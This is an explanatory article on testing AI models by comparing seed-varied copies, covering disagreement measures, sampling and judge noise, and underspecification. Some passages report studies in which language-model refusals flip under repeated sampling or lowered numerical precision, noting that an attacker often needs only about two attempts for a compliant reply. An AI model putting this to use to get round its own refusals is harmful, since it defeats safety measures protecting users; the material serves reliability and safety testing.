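# Disagreement between similarly trained AI models as a test for fragile behaviour

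## Testing a model by comparing it with others like it

Disagreement testing is a way to look for unreliable behaviour in an AI model by comparing it with models almost identical to it. The tester takes several models built for the same task, which may differ only in the random numbers used in their training, gives them the same inputs, and looks for differences in their answers. The models may be image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, or language models, which reply to text with text. Suppose one classifier calls a medical scan healthy and a second, trained in the same way on the same examples, calls it diseased. Even without knowing the correct diagnosis, the tester learns that chance affected at least one of the answers and that somebody should look at the scan.

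### The missing answer key

A tester needs some way to tell whether an output is wrong. Software engineers call this a test oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Sometimes the check is easy, because a program that crashes has failed whatever its output should have been. More often it takes a lot of work. As *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains, for many systems a tester can judge an output only by repeating the work that went into it. For example, someone has to read a contract to check a language model's summary of it.

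Developers of AI models have labelled test sets, which are collections of inputs for which people have written down the answers. But a model in use meets inputs that nobody has labelled, and a good score on the test set is only weak evidence that it will handle those well. The imbalance between labelled and unlabelled inputs is especially clear for language models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) points out that new input text is abundant, while text with human labels is limited and costly.

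Testers who don't know a program's correct output can compare it with the output of a second version, written independently by another team. The computer scientists Davis and Weyuker called this second version a pseudo-oracle. N-version programming, a related method, runs several such versions in service and chooses an output by vote. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes an industrial form of the comparison. At the computer maker DIGITAL, McKeeman and his colleagues wrote a generator of random C programs, fed each program to several C compilers (the software that turns C code into machine instructions), and compared the results. Their scripts discarded tests whose results matched and shortened the others, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, so that an engineer could see the problem.

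The bugs were real. One compiler rejected the legal expression `1 == 1 == 1`, and another evaluated the constant 1.1 as false. New bugs came up every day, most of them in the compilers DIGITAL had brought in for comparison and a significant number in its own. Nobody had to work out beforehand what the random arithmetic should print. McKeeman thought the technique best suited to software that was already good, where differences are rare enough to be worth a person's time. Gulzar, Zhu and Han report in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* that engineers at Google have also adopted it, running the same input through two versions of a program.

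In machine learning, testers can compare either different implementations of the same algorithm or different trained models. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of implementations of two standard algorithms. The comparison exposed 16 faults across seven implementations of naive Bayes and 13 across 19 implementations of k-nearest neighbours. DeepXplore, an early tool for comparing trained models, searches for inputs on which neural networks disagree.

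Disagreements between trained models are harder to interpret and fix than disagreements between conventional programs. When two C compilers disagree, an engineer can often check the written C standard to see which is wrong, then correct a line of code. Two classifiers that tell cats from dogs have no such standard, only their training examples and whatever people mean by "cat", and there is usually no line of code to correct.

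### Seeds, runs and ensembles

A neural network computes its answers using a large collection of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually using a set of examples, normally in shuffled order. A random number generator supplies both the starting weights and the shuffle, and a number called the random seed determines the generator's output. Training a model once from start to finish is called a training run. Runs that use the same recipe and data but different seeds produce models with different weights. These models answer some inputs differently, though their accuracy is often nearly the same. Even two runs with the same seed can produce different models, because parallel hardware does not always add numbers in the same order, and the order affects rounding.

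For a language model, "seed" can mean three things, because chance enters at three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and the pretraining seed sets its starting weights and the order of that text. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, has its own seed. The sampling seed is used after training, to select one of the many possible replies to which the model assigns probabilities. The same model may therefore give two different answers to the same question, and a tester who forgets this will mistake variation within one model for a difference between two.

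An ensemble is a set of models for the same task whose outputs are compared or combined. The basic measure for a pair of models is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which they give different answers. If two classifiers label 30 out of 1,000 photographs differently, their disagreement rate is 3%. When the output is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, two models can't be expected to match exactly, so *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) instead uses the expected squared difference between their predictions, $E[(f(x)-g(x))^2]$ for models $f$ and $g$.

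### What the tester can vary

Changing only the random seed is the smallest change that can be made to training. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) ranks larger changes in increasing order: training settings, such as how far each step moves the weights; architecture (the layout of the network); the objective that training optimises; and the dataset. The researchers collected 82 image models and compared them with one fixed base model. Most comparisons used only models with 74 to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. For each pair, the researchers counted the images that exactly one of the two models got right. This count grew with each larger kind of change, which means that models trained more differently make more of their mistakes on different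 images.

Combining models helps when they make different mistakes. Alone, the base model scored 76.5% and its most dissimilar partner 75.5%, but combined they scored 83.4%.

How much a tester should vary between models depends on what she wants to learn. Large changes expose more errors, since fewer of the models' failures coincide. But if two models differ in seed, architecture and data all at once, she cannot identify what caused a difference in their answers, and she learns little about how fragile the first model is. When only the seed has changed, she can attribute the difference to chance in training, but the models fail in the same way on more inputs, and the comparison cannot reveal those failures.

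Two kinds of variation fall outside the ladder. The first is numerical precision, the number of bits and the format in which a computer stores and multiplies the weights. Operators often lower it to save memory, assuming that behaviour will stay the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, compared the same weights at two precisions, searching for prompts that the model refused at one and complied with at the other. Between two common 16-bit formats, their search succeeded 84% of the time on average. Because they looked for such prompts deliberately, this figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary prompts would produce the same split. But it does show that a change in precision, with no further training, can change whether a model refuses.

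Similar models can also differ in their defences. A developer can protect copies of one language model in different ways, for instance by giving one extra training on refusals and filtering the prompts sent to another. These copies share nearly everything except the protection, so an attack that works on one and fails on the other gives the tester a clue about what the protection does.

### What a difference proves

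If a question has exactly one right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) states the same rule for programs: when two implementations of one specification produce different outputs, at least one must contain a bug. The rule does not identify the faulty model, as Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) stress in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, and both models may be wrong if there are more than two possible answers.

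If the models agree, nothing follows. They may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake. It is tempting to object that agreement surely counts for something, and the same paper on code generation does hold that it suggests correctness. Sometimes it does, but the support comes from an extra assumption about how the errors fall. Take two models that are each right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so an answer on which they agree is right about 99% of the time. If instead they fail on exactly the same questions, they agree on everything and an agreed answer is right 90% of the time, which is what one model would have given alone. The disagreement rate cannot by itself tell a tester how near she is to either case. (A rate of zero could mean two perfect models or two identical bad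 ones.)

Disagreement can still be a useful warning sign on average. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second language model processes the first one's answer without writing its own. On three sets of knowledge and arithmetic questions, the resulting measure of disagreement predicted errors better than measures of the first model's uncertainty. This finding is statistical and concerns particular models and tasks, whereas the rule about differing answers holds for any pair of models.

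The rule assumes that each question has a single right answer, and many don't. McKeeman had already met this problem with compilers, because the C standard leaves some constructs open, so two compilers can behave differently and both be correct. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a photograph of a bucket of oranges. A classifier that names the most prominent object could reasonably say either "bucket" or "oranges", so disagreement between two models may be better evidence of a bad label than of a bad model. The problem is very common with language models, since two good summaries of the same article will hardly ever match word for word.

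The usual way to reduce false alarms is to decide beforehand which outputs count as the same. McKeeman's team printed only a few digits of each fractional number, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as disagreements. Wang and colleagues classified replies as refusals or compliance by the first sentence alone, so a reply that opened with a refusal and went on to harmful content counted as safe. Coarser categories remove more false alarms, but they also hide any real fault that doesn't change an output's category.

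### Wrong, seed-fragile, input-fragile

Discussions of unreliable models tend to conflate three properties. An answer is wrong if it is untrue, and checking this requires an oracle (a source of correct answers). Behaviour is seed-fragile if it changes when the developer retrains the model with a different seed, and observing this requires at least two training runs. Behaviour is input-fragile if it changes when someone alters the input in a way that should not matter.

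Metamorphic testing checks for input-fragility using only one model and no answer key. The tester picks a relation that correct outputs must satisfy and checks whether it holds. For a program that computes sines, sin(*x*) must equal sin(π − *x*) for every *x*. An image classifier should give a mirror image the same label as the original, but Ahuja and colleagues show a widely distributed model that labels a picture of a white shark correctly and labels its mirror image a washbasin. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, applied 36 such relations to three language models in over 561,000 test executions. The method does not replace labels. According to *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, which used the same tool, known correct answers catch more faults where someone is willing to pay for them.

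An invented example shows how much the three properties can differ. Classifiers A, B and C have the same architecture, settings and training data, but different random seeds. Each classifies five photographs of animals and a mirrored copy of each. Each cell in the table gives the answer for the original, then the answer for the mirrored copy.

| Photo | Correct answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
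| 1 | cat | cat / cat | cat / cat | cat / cat |
| 2 | dog | dog / dog | dog / dog | fox / fox |
| 3 | fox | fox / dog | fox / dog | fox / dog |
| 4 | dog | fox / fox | fox / fox | fox / fox |
| 5 | cat | dog / cat | cat / cat | fox / fox |

On the original photos, A and B disagree only on photo 5, a disagreement rate of 20%, while C disagrees with each of them on photos 2 and 5, a rate of 40%. All three models get photo 1 right, but a fourth run with a different seed might get it wrong.

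The answers for Photo 2 are seed-fragile but not input-fragile, since each classifier gives the same answer when the photo is flipped. A and B are right and C is wrong, but the right answers are as seed-fragile as the wrong one, because a developer who had happened to train with C's seed would have shipped the mistake. Seed-fragility is a property of the training recipe on a given input, and a tester cannot detect it by examining a single model.

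Photo 3 is the reverse case. All three classifiers get the original right and give the same wrong answer on the mirrored copy, so comparing them with each other shows no disagreement on either version. Only comparing each classifier's own answers on the two versions reveals the problem. On photo 5 the properties overlap. The three answers all differ, so at least two are wrong, and A's answer also changes from wrong on the original to right on the mirrored copy.

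All three classifiers get photo 4 wrong. Neither changing the seed nor mirroring the photo changes the answer, so both tests pass it as sound. This photo accounts for three of the classifiers' six wrong answers on the original photographs, and those three could have been found only by checking the column of correct answers.

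## Measuring disagreement and removing sampling noise

As a formula, the disagreement rate of models $f$ and $g$ on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$d(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq g(x_i)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. With more than two models, a tester can average the rate over all pairs.

The disagreement rate depends heavily on the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of inputs, even if they never err on the same input, while two models that are each right half the time could disagree on every input. A low disagreement rate may therefore mean that the models make the same mistakes, or just that they make few.

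### Allowing for accuracy

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that separates these two cases. It starts from the observed overlap, $c_{obs}$, which is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. The tester then works out the overlap to expect if two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ made their errors independently:

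$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency is the overlap beyond chance, divided by the most that could lie beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

Two models that each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly have an expected overlap of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the models share 55 of their 100 errors, each also misses 45 questions that the other answers correctly, so the observed overlap is 0.91 and κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. κ is 0 if they share 10 errors, as independent models would on average, and 1 if they share all 100. If they share none, κ falls only to −0.11, because with so few errors the overlap cannot fall far below chance.

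Raw overlap would have been misleading here because it can be high from accuracy alone. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports that two observers who are each 95% accurate and err independently overlap on 90.5% of items. Geirhos and colleagues applied their corrected measure, κ, to sixteen image classifiers and a group of people, using three kinds of altered picture. The classifiers were more consistent with one another than the people were. Between classifiers and people, κ was close to zero for two of the three kinds.

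κ corrects only partly for accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ is undefined for two perfect models, since the formula then divides by zero, and that it can never be high when the accuracies are far apart. Suppose one model is right on 95% of questions and another on 75%, and every error of the better model is also an error of the worse one. Their errors overlap as much as their accuracies allow, yet κ is only 0.27. κ also varies by chance, especially on small test sets. For sets of 160 images, Geirhos and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments with independent observers to measure how far κ strays from zero by chance. A tester with a few hundred prompts should do something similar before drawing strong conclusions from a κ of 0.1.

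Error consistency also ignores what the wrong answers were. In the earlier table of animal photographs, photo 5 showed a cat, but classifier A called it a dog and classifier C called it a fox. The disagreement rate counts that as a difference, while error consistency counts it as a match because both were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that takes the specific wrong answers into account, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It was designed to study what happens when one language model grades or trains another.

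CAPA applies to multiple-choice questions and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Its observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the question set $D$:

$$c^{p}_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

where $O(x)$ is the list of options for question $x$. For the expected agreement, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. A hypothetical pair of independent models would spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, which gives

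$$c^{p}_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}.$$

CAPA then combines the two in the same way as error consistency: $\kappa_p = (c^{p}_{obs} - c^{p}_{exp})/(1 - c^{p}_{exp})$.

In the earlier example of two models with 90% accuracy, suppose that each question has four options and each model puts all its probability on one. The expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. Suppose also that the models chose the same wrong option on 25 of the 55 questions they both got wrong. They were both right on 855, so they agreed on 880 of the 1,000 questions, and $\kappa_p$ = (0.88 − 0.813) / 0.187, or about 0.36. Error consistency was 0.5 for the same pair because it counted the other 30 shared failures as agreement.

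Using probabilities also prevents small differences from looking like large ones. Goel and colleagues give the example of one model that assigns 49% and 51% to two options and another that assigns 51% and 49%. Their top answers differ, but their probabilities are nearly the same. However, the tester needs access to the probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Without them, she can put probability 1 on each model's chosen answer, as in the example above. She still needs correct answers to compute the expected agreement.

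### Disagreement within an ensemble

With an ensemble, a tester often wants a score for each input rather than for each pair of models. The usual one rests on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is: $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, in bits. It is 0 for a model that is certain and 1 for a model that gives two options 50% each. If $p_1, \dots, p_M$ are the members' probabilities for an input and $\bar p$ is their average, then

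$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which is how much an observer would learn about the answer by finding out which member gave it. The table gives its value for four invented ensembles, each made up of two classifiers that choose between "cat" and "dog".

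| Probability of "cat", by member | Total (bits) | Average member uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90%, 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100%, 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first three ensembles have the same total uncertainty for different reasons. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) describes a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Every reasonable model should give both digits substantial probability, so total uncertainty is high and mutual information is low. Mutual information should instead be high on inputs unlike anything in the training data, because the data doesn't constrain the models' predictions there and each model extrapolates differently. Smith and Gal also show that the variance of the members' probabilities is approximately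 proportional to mutual information, which explains why testers who use this simpler score get similar results.

Researchers often call average member uncertainty "aleatoric" (belonging to the data) and mutual information "epistemic" (coming from lack of knowledge). These labels overstate what the two quantities measure. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) notes that the average can be higher or lower than the uncertainty actually in the data, and that it depends strongly on which models are averaged. The theory assumes that the models represent every explanation that fits the training data, weighted by its plausibility, but a tester typically has only a handful of training runs. If the picture in the last row of the table actually shows a dog, both members are certain and wrong, yet their disagreement is zero.

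### How one model disagrees with itself

All of these measures can show disagreement between models that behave identically if the tester applies them to sampled replies. Suppose a language model refuses a certain prompt in 70% of its replies. If a tester samples two replies, the probability that one refuses and the other complies is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. For a model that refuses with probability $q$, this probability is $2q(1-q)$, which reaches 50% when $q$ is one half.

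Now suppose the tester compares this model with a retrained copy that also refuses 70% of the time. One reply from each will differ 42% of the time, although retraining changed nothing. If the copy refuses 80% of the time instead, the replies differ in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of pairs. So a model that really has changed disagrees with the original less often than the original disagrees with itself! A little algebra shows what is going on. For refusal probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$,

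$$q_1(1-q_2) + q_2(1-q_1) = \frac{2q_1(1-q_1) + 2q_2(1-q_2)}{2} + (q_1-q_2)^2.$$

The fraction is the average rate at which two samples from the same model differ, here 37%. Only the squared term, here 1%, reflects a difference between the two models. CAPA's observed agreement is also affected by sampling noise, because it treats answers as random draws. A model with a 70/30 split between two answers scores 0.58, not 1, when compared with an exact copy of itself.

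*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often refusals flip, using four models with 7 to 12 billion weights and 876 harmful requests from two standard collections. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. The seeds affected only the sampling, as Larsen did not retrain any of the models. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a reply. At 0 the model always takes the most probable next piece of text, and at 1 it draws from its probabilities unaltered. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

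A request counted as flipped if its replies did not all get the same label. The table gives the share of requests that flipped.

| Model | All 20 replies | 5 replies at temperature 0 | 5 replies at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

These flip rates are not directly comparable to disagreement rates. One odd reply among 20 is enough for a flip, so the flip rate grows with the number of replies. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, two replies will differ 9.5% of the time, but 20 replies will include both compliance and refusal 64% of the time.

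How much a flip matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Larsen found that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label over all 20 replies for 92.5% of requests. Pooling three replies across temperatures raised agreement to 95.1%, and pooling ten raised it to 97.8%. When a single reply was compared with the majority of five, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because each small sample came from the same replies that determined the majority. They also measure only whether a tester has found the model's usual behaviour, whereas an attacker who can keep asking needs just one compliant reply. Among the 454 combinations of model and request that produced any compliance, the median number of attempts Larsen expected an attacker to need was two.

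Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By this criterion, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A tester who compares two models on a set full of borderline requests will therefore see a lot of disagreement whether or not the models differ.

Setting the temperature to 0 helps a lot, but some flips remained, as the middle column of figures shows. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Larsen thinks rounding differences in parallel hardware are the likely cause. When users will run the model at a higher temperature, testing at 0 measures behaviour they won't get.

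### The same-checkpoint control

Larsen's study shows that a fixed model's results vary, but not how much of the difference between two training runs comes from this variation. To measure that, a tester needs to compare repeated results from one model, and results from separately trained models, on the same task. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* while checking a claim that some mathematics problems are "unlearnable" by reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards correct answers.

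Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,023 problems with five post-training seeds. They counted a problem as difficult for a model if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. To compare two lists of difficult problems, they used Jaccard similarity, the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. With 32 attempts per problem, lists from different training runs had an average similarity of 0.751. About a quarter of the problems on either list therefore appeared on only one, so the seed appears to have a substantial effect.

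They then evaluated one checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, twice with fresh samples. The Jaccard similarity between the two evaluations was 0.798, which is a disagreement of 0.202. The disagreement between different training runs was 0.249, so repeated sampling alone reproduced about 81% of the apparent effect of the seed. With 128 attempts per problem, the figures were 0.123 and 0.166, or about 74%, though the comparison between runs then used only one pair. Most of the disagreement clearly did not require a second training run, but the remaining 19% or 26% is not a clean estimate of the post-training seed's effect, because differences in Jaccard similarity don't simply add up.

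The 10% threshold explains why the noise was so large. If a model's true success rate on a problem is exactly 10%, it has about a 60% chance of solving the problem at most three times in 32 attempts, so two evaluations of the same model classify the problem differently about 48% of the time. Problems far from the threshold hardly ever change lists. From the spread of success rates in their data, Chakma and colleagues predicted that repeated evaluations would have a similarity of 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem, 0.80 with about 40, 0.90 with 242 and 0.95 with 2,111. They fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the data to test them, and both results fell within the predicted ranges. These numbers depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so they would differ for another model or set of problems.

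The control itself is easy to carry out with two models, A and B:

1. Fix the prompts, the temperature, the number of replies per prompt and the method of grading.
2. Evaluate A twice with different sampling seeds, and compute the disagreement between the two evaluations. Do the same for B.
3. Using the same measure and the same number of replies, compute the disagreement between A and B.
4. Compare the result of step 3 with the average from step 2. If it is no higher, allowing for the finite number of prompts, the test has found no effect of retraining.

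For single replies, the identity given earlier shows that the disagreement between A and B minus their average self-disagreement estimates the average of $(q_A - q_B)^2$ over the prompts. For other measures, it is safer to report the two figures side by side. Both figures have to be based on the same number of replies because more replies mean less noise. Measuring self-disagreement with 128 replies would make a disagreement between A and B measured with 32 look more meaningful than it is.

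When a second evaluation is impractical, a tester can simulate one by resampling existing answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether irrelevant text placed before a question changed a language model's accuracy. They collected 20 answers per question without the extra text and 20 with it, then averaged the absolute change in accuracy across questions. Chance alone makes this average positive, because accidental gains and losses don't cancel when their direction is ignored. So the researchers repeatedly drew two artificial groups from the answers without extra text, computed the same average, and subtracted it from the real one. The remainder reached 13.6 percentage points for one of the eight models on one dataset, so noise did not account for the whole change. They describe the subtraction as a correction for the noise floor, not an unbiased estimate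 of the effect.

### Spearman's correction

The other remedy applies to correlations. Suppose a tester estimates how often A and B each refuse each of several hundred prompts, then computes the correlation between the two sets of rates. A high correlation means that both models tend to refuse the same prompts. Sampling noise in the rates moves the correlation towards zero, which makes the models look less alike than they are.

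In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula that undoes this:

$$r_{corrected} = \frac{r_{observed}}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}}.$$

Here $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of measurements. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, define reliability as the share of the variation between items that is signal. If the true values vary across prompts with variance $\tau^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the reliability of one measurement is $\rho_1 = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. Averaging $K$ measurements divides the noise variance by $K$, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula,

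$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}.$$

Suppose the tester has 20 replies from each model to every prompt. She splits A's replies into two sets of ten and computes a refusal rate from each set. The two rates have a correlation of 0.60 across prompts, which is the reliability of a rate based on ten replies. To get the reliability for all 20, she sets $K = 2$ because the number of replies doubles, and the formula gives 2 × 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.75. For B, the two halves have a correlation of 0.50, so the reliability for 20 replies is 1.00 / 1.50 = 0.67. The correlation between A's and B's rates, using all 20 replies, is 0.60. The product of the reliabilities is 0.5 and its square root is 0.71, so the corrected correlation is 0.60 / 0.71 = 0.85, which means that much of the apparent difference between the models' refusal patterns was noise.

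It is easy to forget the Spearman–Brown step in this calculation. If the tester skips it and divides by the square root of 0.60 × 0.50, she gets 1.10, which is impossible for a correlation.

Corrected correlations can also take impossible values, above 1 in magnitude, when the researcher makes no mistakes. Li and Ni compared two scores for how difficult each training image is for a classifier. They analysed each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, separately, with about 500 images per class and two training seeds. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative, and the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 classes. The largest was about 24,000. Using separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities doesn't prevent this, because the correction still divides by an uncertain number that may be almost zero. Li and Ni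 therefore correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by the upper end of each one's plausible range, so that the correction errs on the small side. In simulations with low reliability and at most 100 items, this procedure usually made no correction. With 500 items, it more than halved the average squared error.

The correction can be useful with enough data. In a second analysis, Li and Ni used all 50,000 training images and took the two scores from different training seeds. Their procedure raised a correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. The true value is unknown, but another estimation method gave 0.93.

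In that example the noise came from retraining. Spearman's formula removes whatever varied between the repeated measurements. Li and Ni wanted to know whether two scores measure the same thing, so for them variation from the training seed was noise. A tester who wants to know what the training seed changes needs reliabilities from repeated sampling of fixed models, because with reliabilities from retrained models the formula would remove the effect she is looking for.

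The formula also assumes that the noise averages out to zero and that the errors in the two sets of measurements are independent. Li and Ni found that the errors of their two scores had a correlation of 0.28 when both came from the same training run, so they took the scores from different runs when they analysed all 50,000 images. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the same correction and notes that it is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations. A corrected correlation of 1 would not mean that two models behave identically, because their refusal rates would also be perfectly correlated if B refused every prompt exactly 20 percentage points less often than A.

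### Errors by the judge

So far we have assumed that the labels on the replies are correct. In most large studies, another language model assigns them, and its mistakes can also create disagreement. Suppose this judge labels replies as refusal or compliance and makes independent errors on 4% of them. Two replies that deserve the same label will then get different ones nearly 8% of the time.

In Larsen's data, some requests got exactly the same text from a model five times, so any difference in the labels on those replies must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 (5.8%) for Qwen 2.5 7B. Judge noise therefore accounts for at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0. The judge ran at temperature 1, which probably contributed. A tester can easily make the same check by having the judge grade some replies twice, and can reduce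 the noise by running the judge at temperature 0.

Two different judges disagreed far more often than one judge disagreed with itself. Larsen also had a larger Llama model grade about 35,000 of the replies, and its labels matched those of Claude 3.5 Haiku 89.1% of the time. Since most replies were refusals, about 71% would have matched by chance. Cohen's κ, which applies the formula for error consistency to the labels themselves, was 0.62. The most common mismatch was a reply that the Llama judge labelled a refusal and Claude labelled partial compliance. The choice of judge changed Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate, which was 27.3% with one judge and 32% with the other.

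Some of the flipping comes from the unclear borders of the middle category, partial compliance. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when Larsen merged partial compliance with compliance, and 11.4% when Larsen merged it with refusal. For the two models that both judges graded, keeping only the replies on which the judges agreed lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns that this drop doesn't measure judge error alone, because the filter also discards replies that really were borderline.

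The same-checkpoint control accounts for the judge's random errors, provided that the judge grades each evaluation afresh, but not for its consistent ones. If a judge always mistakes one model's polite style of refusal for partial compliance, the two evaluations of that model will match each other and differ from the other model's, just as they would if retraining had changed the model's willingness to comply. To find such an error, somebody has to read a sample of the replies and label them by hand, which Larsen's study did not include.

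## What changes when only the random seed changes

Two models trained with the same data, architecture and settings may still disagree after a tester accounts for sampling noise and the judge's mistakes. The remaining disagreement comes from chance in training, and its size depends heavily on what the tester measures. A new seed usually changes accuracy on ordinary inputs very little, but it can change a score on distorted or hostile inputs by tens of percentage points.

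### Many models that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute this pattern to what they call underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept back for testing. Neither training nor the usual test favours one of these models over the others, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one the developer gets. Other researchers had already noticed that a learning problem can have many good solutions, but D'Amour and colleagues showed how differently those solutions can behave on inputs unlike the training data.

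The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model, not a neural network. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β or D individually. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the standard epidemic model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 15% with the second. In their simulation, the fitted pair depended on where the search began, and two equally good fits could predict peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

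A model with good test scores can fail in use because of underspecification, but also because its training data point to the wrong answer. One classifier of skin lesions relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous. Any model that does as well as possible on such data will use the ink, whatever its seed, so the retrained copies fail together and comparing them does not reveal the problem. Copies differ only where the data are consistent with more than one behaviour. When a developer does find a difference, she learns that the same recipe and data can produce a model that behaves better than the worst copy and is just as accurate.

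To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model several times, changing only the seed or some similarly arbitrary choice, and check that all the copies score about the same on held-out data. Then they run the copies on stress tests, inputs built to probe something that held-out data does not cover. If the stress-test scores differ, the researchers ask whether the spread is large compared with the spread on held-out data or the differences between architectures, whether held-out scores predict it, and whether it reflects systematic differences between the copies. They describe the method as conservative, since a few retrainings sample only some of the models the pipeline could return, and behaviour that stays the same across them may still be underspecified.

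One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet with different seeds. It also used 30 copies of a larger classifier called BiT. The BiT copies all started from one pretrained network and differed only in the initialization and seed of their later training on ImageNet. The stress tests were ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings, and distorted versions of the ImageNet test pictures. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, followed by the standard deviation across copies.

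| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

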